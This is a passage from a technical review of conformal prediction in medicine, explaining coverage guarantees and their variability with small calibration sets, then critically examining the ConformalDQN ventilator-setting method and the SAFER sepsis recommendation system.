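$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad 1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds, but coverage may be higher than the upper one.

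The $n+1$ in the formula for $k$ counts the new patient along with the $n$ calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, $k$ is 19, so the cutoff is the 19th score and the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. The 18th score would cover 90% of the calibration cases, but its coverage for a new patient would be only 18/21, or 85.7%.

The argument doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the blood oxygen distribution. Statisticians therefore call the method "distribution-free", though it still makes assumptions.

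The main assumption is exchangeability, which is weaker than independence. Patients drawn at random from one list, without repeats, are exchangeable but not independent. Exchangeability fails if, for example, the hospital starts admitting sicker patients after calibration. Their scores may then tend to rank near the top among the calibration scores.

The model must also not have learned from the calibration cases. Models usually make smaller errors on cases they have trained on, so the threshold would be too low for new patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out in an exercise that even comparing two finished models on the calibration set and keeping the better one breaks the guarantee. The chosen model's errors on those cases are probably small partly by luck. Researchers can avoid this by using other data to choose the model.

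Finally, coverage refers to the recorded value, which may be wrong. If a laboratory mislabels 5% of its samples, a valid 90% set contains the recorded label 90% of the time but may contain the correct label less often.

### A hospital that calibrates once

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over new patients and over the random draw of the calibration set. If a thousand hospitals each drew their own 19 calibration patients and made an interval for one new patient, about 900 of the intervals would contain the true value.

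A real hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and applies the same threshold to all later patients. If it calibrates on 19 patients whose blood oxygen was easy to predict, its threshold might be 14 mmHg instead of 22. Its intervals will then be too narrow for all later patients, even if other hospitals' intervals are wide enough.

Averaging over patients can also hide differences between groups. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90% coverage overall on a set of chest X-rays, but 84% in one of the two classes. The marginal figure alone implies very little about an individual patient. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of patients have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$ given their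 own data. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of patients have coverage of at least 50%.

For the luck of the calibration draw, there is an exact answer if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Replace each score by its percentile among all possible patients. The percentiles of the calibration cases are then random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hospital's actual coverage is the percentile of its threshold, which is the $k$-th smallest of those $n$ numbers. If scores don't tie, that quantity has a known distribution:

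$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. With 19 calibration cases, coverage follows Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Nine calibrations in ten give a coverage between about 77% and 98%. With 3,000 cases, coverage follows Beta(2701, 300), the standard deviation falls to 0.55 points, and nine calibrations in ten give a coverage between 89.1% and 90.9%.

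The table gives the results of this formula for an intended coverage of 90%.

| Calibration cases | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 19.7% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 | 19.8% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11.2% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 | below 0.001% |
| 3,000 | 90.0% | 0.5 | below 0.001% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail determines how often a hospital gets a bad threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes, but these cases must be independent. A ventilated patient can contribute up to 18 four-hour windows, so 3,000 windows might come from fewer than 200 patients, and the spread would then be wider than the table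 shows.

### The test on tissue images

In *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of calibrating once on medical data. They trained a model on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types. They then drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images from one part of the remaining images, and measured the coverage each set produced on the other part. The intended coverage was 90%.

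Average coverage across calibration sets was above 90% at every set size, as the theory requires. But 19% of the sets of 10 images gave coverage below 85%, and this shortfall largely disappeared only with 200 images.

The Beta formula predicts 19.7% for sets of 10, so the experiment confirms known mathematics on real images. Kladny and colleagues mainly object to how people use the theory. Researchers often advertise that conformal prediction works with a calibration set of any size. This is true on average, but only across repeated recalibrations with fresh patients, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible in clinical practice. They warn that a clinic with a small calibration set could trust the method without good reason.

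### A guarantee for the calibration set in use

Kladny and colleagues recommend a guarantee that is conditional on the calibration set. It comes from Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and has two error rates. One, $\tilde\alpha$, is the share of future patients whose sets may miss, and it is larger than the α used for the threshold. The other, δ, is the chance that the calibration draw was so unlucky that even $\tilde\alpha$ doesn't hold:

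$$P_D\Big(P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid D\big) \ge 1-\tilde\alpha\Big) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{if}\quad \delta \ge \mathrm{Bin}_{n,\tilde\alpha}\big(\lfloor \alpha(n+1) - 1 \rfloor\big)$$

$D$ is the calibration set, and $\mathrm{Bin}_{n,\tilde\alpha}(j)$ is the probability of at most $j$ successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\tilde\alpha$. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, $j$ is 1. For $\tilde\alpha = 0.2$, the probability of at most one success in 19 trials is 0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁸, or 8.3%. The hospital can therefore be 91.7% confident that its coverage is at least 80%.

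With 95% confidence, the guaranteed coverage is about 77% for 19 calibration cases, 86% for 200, 88% for 1,000 and 89% for 3,000. Kladny and colleagues say the guarantee is informative only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for common conditions, since a big hospital can collect 1,000 independent cases, but needing so many cases is a serious obstacle for rare conditions.

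A hospital that wants high confidence of at least 90% coverage, not just 90% on average, can set the threshold with a stricter α. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to calculate this α from the Beta distribution. For 95% confidence with 3,000 cases, it is only slightly stricter, at about 0.091 instead of 0.1. With 19 cases, 95% confidence is impossible, because even with the largest score as the threshold, the chance of coverage below 90% would be 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The hospital would need at least 29 cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a similar change to the threshold for this reason.

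Coverage measured on a finite test set also varies by chance with the cases in that set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, its standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, one calibration gave coverages of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. Shortfalls of that size would be unremarkable with 1,000 cases in each set. They don't show that the method failed, but the study rightly does not claim to have met its targets.

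### Valid sets that are too large to use

A rule can reach 90% coverage while ignoring the patient, by listing every possible answer nine times in ten and no answer the tenth time. Vovk therefore separates validity (reaching the intended coverage) from efficiency (keeping the sets small). The conformal guarantee concerns only validity. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration data, so the method produces larger sets to maintain coverage.

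The interval from 53 to 97 mmHg doesn't settle even the direction of the change, because a doctor might raise the oxygen at 53 and lower it at 97. A lower error rate requires a wider interval. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 19 errors, 31 mmHg, and the interval runs from 44 to 106. With α = 0.01, the formula requires the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method returns every possible value. A finite interval at a 1% error rate requires at least 99 calibration cases.

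This happens in clinical studies too. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* tested several conformal methods on a model that sorts narrowing of the spinal canal into four grades. At α = 0.05, one method reached 100% coverage by listing all four grades for every patient, which is useless to a doctor. The lung cancer study used a target of 80% coverage because 90–95% would have left many more patients with both answers in their sets. The lower target may give patients clearer answers, but it allows errors in up to one case in five.

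How small a prediction set must be depends on the decision, and doctors can best judge that. But *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) found 14 papers that applied conformal prediction to clinical problems, and most of the researchers worked without input from practising clinicians.

A better model makes the sets smaller, and so can a better score. The absolute error gives every patient an interval of the same width, which is wasteful when some patients are much easier to predict than others. One alternative divides the error by an estimate $u(x)$ of how uncertain the model is about this patient:

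$$s(x,y) = \frac{|y-\hat f(x)|}{u(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \hat f(x) \pm \hat q\,u(x)$$

If the threshold is 1.8, a stable patient with an uncertainty of 5 mmHg gets an interval of ±9 mmHg, and an unstable patient with an uncertainty of 20 mmHg gets ±36 mmHg.

Another method, conformalized quantile regression, trains the model to predict a low and a high value directly, then uses the calibration cases to correct both. If the model predicts a range of 60 to 90 mmHg and calibration shows that such ranges are too narrow by 4 mmHg at each end, the interval becomes 56 to 94 mmHg. If the ranges are too wide, the interval shrinks. Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer this method because a measure of uncertainty such as $u(x)$ may not be proportional to the interval width needed for a given error rate.

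For classifiers, a common alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. The set then includes labels in that order until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the set for the patient with a 0.88 probability of pneumonia still contains one cause, while the set for the patient with the less certain diagnosis contains three, since the top two add up to only 0.75 (0.45 + 0.30). This score produces larger sets on average than the basic one, but is less likely to miss the true label in hard cases.

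Angelopoulos and Bates also list the disagreement within an ensemble of models as a possible $u(x)$. Multiplying this disagreement by the threshold $\hat q$ then gives the margin of error. But researchers can compute $\hat q$ only if they know the true value for every calibration case. They know this value for blood oxygen, because staff measure it later. Hospital records don't contain the true Q-value of a ventilator setting under a new policy, because nobody has followed that policy.

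## How does ConformalDQN choose ventilator settings, and what did its test show?

Hospital records don't contain Q-values, so ConformalDQN calibrates on the recorded settings that clinicians chose. One neural network estimates the value of each setting, and another how likely a clinician would be to choose it. Conformal prediction sets a minimum likelihood, and the policy picks the setting with the highest estimated value among those that meet it. Eghbali and colleagues published the method in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference.

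### Training two networks together

Eghbali and colleagues randomly divided their 29,270 patients into four groups. They kept all of each patient's four-hour windows in the same group, so no patient used for training also appeared in calibration or testing.

| Group | Patients | Windows | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17,562 | 146,449 | Fitting the networks |
| Validation | 2,927 | 24,609 | Developing the model |
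| Calibration | 2,927 | 23,605 | Setting the conformal threshold |
| Test | 5,854 | 48,715 | Measuring performance |

The average patient has 8.3 windows, less than half of the maximum of 18.

The value network is a double Q-network. The imitation network, $P_\omega(a \mid s)$, gives each of the 343 actions a probability of being the clinician's choice. Both learn from the training windows by minimizing one sum:

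$$L = \big(r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2 \;-\; \log P_\omega(a \mid s) \;+\; c\,\lVert i \rVert^2$$

The squared error term comes from ordinary double Q-learning, in which $Q_{\theta'}$ is an older copy of the current network $Q_\theta$. The logarithm penalizes the imitation network for giving a low probability to the action the clinician took. The penalty is 1.2 for a probability of 0.30 and 3.5 for 0.03. The last term, with weight $c$, penalizes large raw outputs $i$, which the network converts into probabilities. If all the outputs were zero, every action would have the same probability, so this term discourages overconfident predictions.

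ConformalDQN's design closely resembles the version of batch-constrained Q-learning that Fujimoto and colleagues tested on Atari games in 2019. That method has the same pair of networks and a similar penalty on raw outputs. Unlike that method, ConformalDQN sets its cutoff by calibration and applies it only when choosing an action. Fujimoto and colleagues also apply theirs to the learning target.

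ConformalDQN's Q-values are therefore calculated as if the policy could take any of the 343 actions at later steps, although it usually can't. In an example with invented numbers, settings A and B both pass the cutoff. After A, the cutoff rules out the action with the highest estimate, 1.00, and the best permitted action is worth 0.50. After B, the best action is worth 0.70 and is permitted. With a discount factor of 0.75 and no reward in between, the learning targets are 0.75 for A and 0.525 for B, so the policy picks A. B would have been better, because A is worth only 0.375 when later choices are limited to permitted actions, while B is still worth 0.525.

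### From clinicians' choices to permitted settings

After training, Eghbali and colleagues give each calibration window a nonconformity score of $1 - P_\omega(a_i \mid s_i)$, where $a_i$ is the action the clinician took. The score is high when the clinician's choice surprised the imitation network. They sort the scores and take the threshold $\hat q$ in the usual way. With α = 0.15 and all 23,605 windows, it is the 20,066th smallest score. An action must then have a probability of at least $1-\hat q$, here called the bar, to enter the set of "confident" actions:

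$$A_c(s) = \{a : P_\omega(a \mid s) \ge 1-\hat q\}$$

A smaller example shows what this does. With 19 calibration windows and α = 0.15, the threshold is the 17th smallest score. Suppose the three lowest probabilities that the network gave to the clinicians' actual choices were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The 17th smallest score is then 0.97, and the bar is 0.03. For a new patient, the networks might produce these numbers:

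| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | PEEP (cmH2O) | FiO2 (%) | Probability | Q-value | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5–10 | 0–5 | 35–40 | 0.34 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 5–7.5 | 0–5 | 35–40 | 0.22 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 5–7.5 | 5–7 | 45–50 | 0.04 | 0.61 | Yes |
| above 15 | 13–15 | 35–40 | 0.001 | 0.97 | No |

The other 339 actions share the remaining probability, and none of them reaches 0.03. Plain double Q-learning would choose the very large breaths because their Q-value is 0.97, which is probably an overestimate. ConformalDQN's filter rules them out, as intended, and the algorithm chooses the action valued at 0.61. It still picks the permitted action that clinicians would use least, because it compares permitted actions only by their Q-values.

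### What the 85% refers to

Eghbali and colleagues state the guarantee as $P(a^* \in A_c) \ge 1-\alpha$ and call $a^*$ "an optimal behavioral action". "Optimal" is misleading, because the calibration formula uses the clinicians' actions whether or not they were good decisions. If the calibration windows and the new ones are exchangeable, the method guarantees that the set contains the clinician's action at least 85% of the time on average.

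If the trained networks stayed the same but the outcomes in the calibration records were swapped, so that every patient who died was marked as a survivor and every survivor as dead, the threshold would not change, because its formula contains only states and actions. The sets and the 85% guarantee would also stay the same. The guarantee therefore can't contain any information about survival or lung injury.

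The guarantee also applies only to the set, not to the action the policy picks from it. In the example, clinicians would choose the same action as the policy for about 4 in 100 patients like this one. The 85% doesn't limit the error in the Q-value of 0.61 or imply that this action is better than the one clinicians use most.

The set contains the clinician's choice 85% of the time on average across patients. For this patient, the three permitted actions have a total probability of 0.60. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the set contains the clinician's choice for only 60% of patients like this one, so the rate must be above 85% for others to reach the average.

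The filter can still be useful, because actions that clinicians often take with similar patients are backed by more records, and few of them are likely to be disastrous. But this informal argument, which also supports batch-constrained Q-learning, depends on how good past practice was. If clinicians habitually used breaths that doctors now consider too large, the filter will readily allow them.

Conformal prediction adds a measure of how restrictive the filter is. With α = 0.15, the filter would have forbidden the clinicians' own choice in up to about 15% of windows. Some of those choices were probably mistakes and others were probably unusual treatment for patients who needed it, but the calibration doesn't separate the two.

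To bound the outcome, a method would have to predict it. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (NeurIPS 2025) constructs intervals for a policy's total reward. These intervals are closer to what a doctor would want to know, but they are much harder to calibrate from hospital records.

### When no setting reaches the bar

Sometimes every action's probability falls below the threshold, leaving no allowed actions. The policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value among all 343, however unlikely a clinician would be to choose it. Suppose the threshold is 0.03 and a patient is so unlike those in the training data that the imitation network spreads its probability evenly. Each action then has a probability of 1/343, or about 0.003, so none passes and the policy can choose the very large breaths with their Q-value of 0.97. The restriction therefore disappears for the least familiar kind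 of patient, for whom Q-values are also most likely to be too high.

The set is empty exactly when the most likely action's probability is below the bar. If the bar is 1/343 or lower, the set can never be empty, because at least one of the 343 probabilities must be that high. With a bar of 0.03, the set is empty if, for example, the network splits the probability equally among 40 actions and gives the rest zero, because each of the 40 then has a probability of 0.025. This could happen with an ordinary patient whom different clinicians would treat in many slightly different ways.

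It also may not happen with a very unusual patient, because neural networks often make confident predictions about cases unlike their training data. If the network wrongly gives one action a probability of 0.60, that action passes, and the policy stays within settings that are common for some other kind of patient. The penalty on raw outputs makes this overconfidence less likely, but it also spreads the probabilities, which makes empty sets more likely.

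The guarantee limits how often the rule can fail because of an empty set, but only for patients like those in the calibration set. An empty set never contains the clinician's action, so it always counts as a miss, and misses make up at most 15% of windows on average. In the test set of 48,715 windows, about 7,300 could have had empty sets without breaking the guarantee.

Batch-constrained Q-learning handles part of this problem better. Its cutoff is relative to the probability of the most likely action, so that action always passes and the set is never empty. On Atari, Fujimoto and colleagues set the ratio at 0.3. If 40 actions were equally likely and the rest far less likely, the method would permit only those 40, while ConformalDQN would permit all 343. If all 343 were equally likely, both methods would permit every action and leave the choice to the Q-values.

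Treating an empty set as if it contained every answer is reasonable when a person reads the set. In the lung cancer study, replacing empty sets with both possible answers in effect showed readers that the model couldn't decide. ConformalDQN uses the same convention but then picks the action with the highest estimated value from the full list, so an empty set, which signals uncertainty, leaves the policy free to choose any action. It would be safer, and easy, to have the policy return the clinicians' most likely action, or give no recommendation and alert staff.

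The rule also makes α hard to use as a safety control. Lowering α lowers the bar and lets in rarer actions, whereas a lower α normally means more caution. In the example with 19 calibration windows, changing α from 0.15 to 0.05 lowers the bar from 0.03 to 0.01. At α = 0.01, the threshold would have to be the 20th score, but there are only 19, so every action passes.

Raising α tightens the filter at first, but it also produces more empty sets. If α = 0.5 gave a threshold of 0.15, every patient whose most likely action had a probability below 0.15 would get an unrestricted recommendation. At either extreme of α, the method reduces to plain double Q-learning. A hospital that chose 99% coverage because it seemed safer would therefore get a less cautious policy.

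### The scores and the survival rates

Eghbali and colleagues trained each model five times and scored the policies with FQE, using only the final reward for 90-day survival. To convert the scores into survival rates, they grouped patients by the value of the physicians' treatment, calculated the share of each group that survived, and looked up the rate for the group matching each policy's average score.

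The last column of the table gives a simpler conversion for comparison. If the only rewards are +1 for survival and −1 for death, without discounting, a survival probability of $p$ has a value of $v = p - (1-p)$, so $p = (1+v)/2$.

| Policy | FQE score | Reported survival | $(1+v)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.491 ± 0.001 | 74.90% | 74.6% |
| DeepVent | 0.581 ± 0.025 | 81.65% | 79.1% |
| ConformalDQN | 0.639 ± 0.026 | 83.89% | 82.0% |

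The reported conversion and the simple formula nearly agree for physicians, but the reported figures for DeepVent and ConformalDQN are two to three points higher than the formula gives. ConformalDQN's estimated advantage over physicians is 9.0 percentage points as reported and 7.4 by the formula.

The rough agreement suggests that the evaluation used a discount factor close to 1. Eghbali and colleagues give a factor of 0.75 for training but don't state one for evaluation. With 0.75, the final reward would shrink to about 0.12 over an episode of 8.3 windows, so a group with 75% survival would have a value of about 0.06, far below the scores of around 0.5.

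Kondrup and colleagues ran FQE for DeepVent with d3rlpy, a library whose default discount factor for FQE is 0.99. At 0.99, the final reward keeps about 93% of its size, and scores of 0.581 and 0.639 correspond to survival of 81.3% and 84.4%, close to the reported figures. For physicians, the corresponding survival is 76.4%, which is further from the reported figure.

If so, the Q-values that choose the settings and the values in the table measure different things. Training with 0.75 gives heavy weight to changes in the severity score over the next few windows, while the evaluation almost entirely measures survival. The evaluation's focus is reasonable because survival matters more, but a doctor who saw a Q-value of 0.61 next to a recommended setting could not convert it into an 80.5% chance of survival.

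The survival rates warrant more caution than the scores. The 83.89% comes from patients whose treatment by ordinary clinicians had a value near 0.64, and those patients were probably less ill before treatment. Their survival doesn't show what would happen if ConformalDQN treated the average patient. All of these figures are also subject to any error in FQE, which uses no data from patients treated by the new policy.

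The published margins of error are also too small. For 5,854 patients with 75% survival, chance differences between patients alone give the average outcome a standard error of about 0.011 on the scale from −1 to +1, but the margin for physicians is 0.001. The margins seem to reflect mainly differences between training runs and to leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients.

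The comparison with DeepVent is weaker evidence for ConformalDQN than it first appears. Kondrup and colleagues reported a score of 0.743 for DeepVent on the earlier edition of the database, where physicians scored 0.502. When Eghbali and colleagues retrained DeepVent on newer data, its score fell to 0.581, although physicians scored almost the same as before. ConformalDQN scored 0.639, which is above the retrained DeepVent but below DeepVent's original score.

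The two teams used different records and training settings. Kondrup and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, and Eghbali and colleagues for at most 30,000, so the retrained DeepVent may not have performed as well as it could. DeepVent scored 0.79 in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which uses other settings and different patients. Its score thus varies by about 0.2 between studies, more than three times ConformalDQN's lead of 0.058.

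### The link with mortality

Eghbali and colleagues also tested whether low Q-values at the start of ventilation were associated with later deaths. The correlation between Q-values and mortality was −0.563 for ConformalDQN, −0.429 for DeepVent's method and −0.410 for a deep Q-network without a safeguard. They take the stronger correlation as evidence that ConformalDQN predicts outcomes better.

That may be true, but predicting who will die is different from predicting which setting would help. A network whose Q-values depended only on how ill the patient was, and not on the ventilator settings, could score well on this test but would be useless for choosing between settings.

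The conformal filter probably didn't cause the improvement either. Eghbali and colleagues say they used the state-action pairs in the test records, and the filter changes which action the policy takes but not the Q-value of a recorded action. A difference this large must then come from training. Perhaps the value and imitation networks share layers, so learning to predict clinicians' choices also improved the Q-values. An experiment with the same networks but no conformal threshold would have settled this.

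Eghbali and colleagues also compared the settings that the policies chose. ConformalDQN tended to choose a PEEP of 0–5 cmH2O, breaths of 5–7.5 mL/kg and a high FiO2 of about 55%. They call these choices conservative, which fits the breaths but fits the high oxygen less well, because oxygen can be toxic at high levels. Clinicians usually raise PEEP and oxygen together when a patient's lungs are failing. The charts show each setting separately, so we can't tell from them whether ConformalDQN does the same.

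### The test on unusual patients

Eghbali and colleagues tested ConformalDQN outside its usual conditions by repeating Kondrup's comparison of average starting Q-values for outliers and other patients. The outliers were the 5,942 patients, about 20% of the total, who had an extreme starting measurement. Double Q-learning's averages exceeded 1, the highest possible value, especially for outliers. The averages for DeepVent and ConformalDQN stayed below 1 in both groups.

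These patients are unusual, but they aren't new to the model. The training, validation, calibration and test sets together contain all 29,270 patients, and the outlier group is larger than the test set of 5,854, so some outliers must come from the other three sets. Eghbali and colleagues describe no step that removes them. If the random split distributed outliers like other patients, about 60% of them were in the training set. A patient with a very high creatinine level from the same Boston hospital is a much easier test than a patient from another hospital, or one with a disease that the records don't contain.

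An average below 1 could also hide the empty-set problem. If 5% of outliers had an empty set and a value of 1.5, and the rest averaged 0.60, the overall average would be 0.645. Eghbali and colleagues conclude that ConformalDQN recommends more conservative actions in unfamiliar situations, but its rule can produce less conservative ones whenever the imitation network is unsure, and they don't report the actions it chose for outliers.

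### The missing measurements

The most surprising omission is coverage, or how often the conformal set contained the recorded action. The test data include a recorded action for every window, so Eghbali and colleagues could have calculated this rate and compared it with 85%. This simple calculation is the only direct check of the coverage that conformal methods are meant to provide. A large shortfall would point to a mistake in the code or a difference between the calibration and test windows.

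The paper also doesn't report how many actions the sets contain. If most sets contain one or two, ConformalDQN is close to imitating clinicians, and the Q-values hardly matter. If most contain 30, the Q-values almost entirely determine the choice, and the filter removes only the rarest actions. Without the set sizes, readers can't tell which kind of policy scored 0.639.

The frequency of empty sets, which matters most for safety, is also unreported. If it were 0.1%, the weakness in the rule would seldom matter for patients like these. If it were 10%, one recommendation in ten would come from plain double Q-learning, which often chose breaths above 15 mL/kg when Kondrup and colleagues tested it. The threshold is unpublished too, so readers can't work out whether empty sets are possible.

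Eghbali and colleagues chose α = 0.15 because the model performed best with it, and they don't list the other values they tried. The choice doesn't affect the guarantee if they made it using the validation data before looking at the calibration scores. But it means that 15% is not a risk that doctors judged acceptable. A researcher could skip calibration, try several thresholds directly and arrive at the same policy. Any benefit of the policy would then come from restricting rare actions, and the conformal calculation would only describe the restriction.

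The natural comparison would have been with batch-constrained Q-learning, which has the same parts except the conformal step. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* had already applied it in 2024 to two large American databases, in a system called EZ-Vent, to keep the policy close to physicians' choices. Eghbali and colleagues mention batch-constrained methods in their introduction but don't test one. They list imitation of clinicians as a comparison, and the frequency of unsafe settings and the time patients spend in target ranges as measures, but publish no numbers for any of these.

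### The case for the method, and later work

Eghbali and colleagues give three reasons for choosing conformal prediction over ensembles and Bayesian methods, which estimate uncertainty by considering many plausible models. The first is that conformal prediction needs no assumptions about physiology or how patients respond to ventilation. This is correct, but only because its guarantee does not cover how patients respond.

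The ConformalDQN paper also lists the method's light computation as an advantage, and this argument is strong. Calibration requires one pass through the held-out windows and a sort of their scores, while an ensemble may need dozens or even hundreds of networks. ConformalDQN does need an extra imitation network, but that adds little computation by comparison.

Their remaining reason is that clinicians could adjust the threshold without retraining the model. That is convenient, but each new threshold creates a new policy, and the score of 0.639 applies only to the one Eghbali and colleagues tested. A doctor who changed the threshold at the bedside would be using a policy that nobody had evaluated, and it might be less cautious than intended because of the empty-set rule.

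One of the two extensions proposed for ConformalDQN is to recommend exact settings instead of ranges. IntelliLung (*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, AAAI 2026) already does this for most of its settings, but without a conformal filter.

The other extension is a threshold that varies with the patient's state. This could reduce the differences in coverage between patients, such as the 60% in the earlier example. A lower threshold for patients with many plausible settings would also prevent some empty sets. Coverage would still refer to the clinician's choice, not the patient's outcome.

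*UNIQ*, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026, comes closest to this idea. It trains several value estimates, uses split conformal prediction to bound their uncertainty, and learns more cautiously in states with little data. Because the bound affects training, it can change the Q-values, which ConformalDQN's filter cannot do. But UNIQ was tested on simulated robots, not on patient records.

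Nobody appears to have published a replication of ConformalDQN or a direct successor. The 2026 study that gave DeepVent a score of 0.79 also tested batch-constrained and double Q-learning, but not ConformalDQN.

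## What else in a treatment policy can carry a conformal bound?

ConformalDQN's 85% refers to how often the permitted settings include the one the clinician chose. A doctor would probably rather know whether a particular recommendation is sound, what will happen to the patient who gets it, or how often the system's advice does harm. Researchers have built conformal bounds aimed at each of these questions, but a bound often covers less than its name suggests.

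### Choosing which recommendations to show

A treatment system can withhold recommendations that fail a statistical test. *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes a system of the same name that does this for sepsis. The system uses bedside measurements and clinical notes to predict which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses clinicians will give in the next four hours. It recommends the combination it predicts, so it imitates clinicians and doesn't use reinforcement learning.

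Shen and colleagues assume that the recorded treatments of survivors are reliable examples to learn from, and that the treatments of patients who died may not be. They train one network on all patients and another only on survivors, then measure how much the two disagree about each patient:

$$\kappa = \sum_{l=1}^{25} p(l)\,\ln\frac{p(l)}{p^{+}(l)}$$

Here $p(l)$ is the main network's probability for dose combination $l$, and $p^{+}(l)$ is the survivor network's. If the two networks agree exactly, κ is zero. Suppose only two combinations are plausible and the survivor network gives each 50%. If the main network gives them 70% and 30%, κ is 0.08, and if it gives them 80% and 20%, κ is 0.19.

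A recommendation counts as unreliable if κ reaches a cutoff $c$. Shen and colleagues fit another model that predicts κ from the patient's data, and use its predictions to calculate a conformal p-value for each new patient. Leaving out ties, the formula is

$$p = \frac{m + U}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration patients, and $m$ is the number of them who had an unreliable recommendation but a lower predicted κ than the new patient. $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means that few of the unreliable cases looked as safe as this one. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 99 calibration patients had unreliable recommendations, and only one of those 20 had a lower predicted κ than the new patient. With $U = 0.5$, the p-value is 1.5/100, or 0.015.

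The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, then selects the patients. It sorts the p-values of $J$ new patients from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $r$ at which the p-value is no more than $\alpha r/J$. Everyone up to that rank gets a recommendation. Suppose five patients have p-values of 0.015, 0.03, 0.055, 0.12 and 0.18. With α = 0.1, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the first three patients get recommendations.

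If calibration patients and new patients are independent draws from the same population, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate (the expected share of unreliable recommendations among those shown) at or below α.

### What SAFER's error rate means

SAFER's proof doesn't support Shen and colleagues' statement that clinicians can trust that the "expected fraction of incorrect recommendations remains safely bounded". In the proof, "unreliable" only means that SAFER's two networks disagree by more than the cutoff. If both gave 99% probability to the same harmful dose, κ would be almost zero and the recommendation would count as reliable. The networks learned from overlapping groups of patients treated by the same clinicians, so they may well share mistakes.

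The test also seems unnecessary. κ depends only on the outputs of the two networks, and both can process a new patient's data before anyone chooses a treatment. SAFER could therefore calculate κ and withhold every recommendation at or above the cutoff, with no errors and no calibration set. Conformal p-values are useful when the quantity of interest is still unknown when the decision is made, such as whether the treatment will work.

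Shen and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.4 and measured power, the share of reliable recommendations that pass the test. At the strictest cutoff, 0.1, power stayed close to zero until α reached 0.7. At that cutoff, a hospital that wanted more than a few recommendations would have had to accept that up to 70% of them might be unreliable by SAFER's definition.

At a looser cutoff, power was already close to 1 at α = 0.1, and the false discovery rate levelled off at 0.1. The formula suggests that this happened because a p-value can't be much larger than the share of calibration patients with unreliable recommendations, so everyone passes once α exceeds that share. In the example with 20 unreliable cases out of 99, no p-value can exceed 0.21. The reported curves would fit a population in which about 70% of patients reach the strict cutoff and about 10% reach the looser one. If so, the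 procedure went from selecting almost nobody to selecting almost everybody, and did little to separate reliable recommendations from unreliable ones.

The guarantee is weaker still for a doctor who treats patients one at a time. With a single patient, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule shows the recommendation if the p-value is at most α. This limits the chance that a patient gets an unreliable recommendation, but it doesn't limit the share of shown recommendations that are unreliable. If α is 0.1 and only 15% of patients get a recommendation, up to two thirds of those recommendations could be unreliable.

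SAFER predicted clinicians' choices well. Shen and colleagues used data from 3,545 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and 23,236 in MIMIC-IV. Among survivors, SAFER's top three predictions included the clinicians' choice in 85% of cases in MIMIC-III and 87% in MIMIC-IV. The best competing method reached 83% in each dataset. High scores were fairly easy to reach because one dose combination made up 61% of treatments.

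Shen and colleagues also report reductions in mortality of 0.39 and 0.46. The paper defines these as differences in the death rate, which is impossible because only 12% and 16% of the patients died. They may be relative reductions. Both estimates come from a network that Shen and colleagues trained to predict death from the patient's data and treatment, and then applied to SAFER's recommendations. The conformal calibration doesn't cover these estimates.

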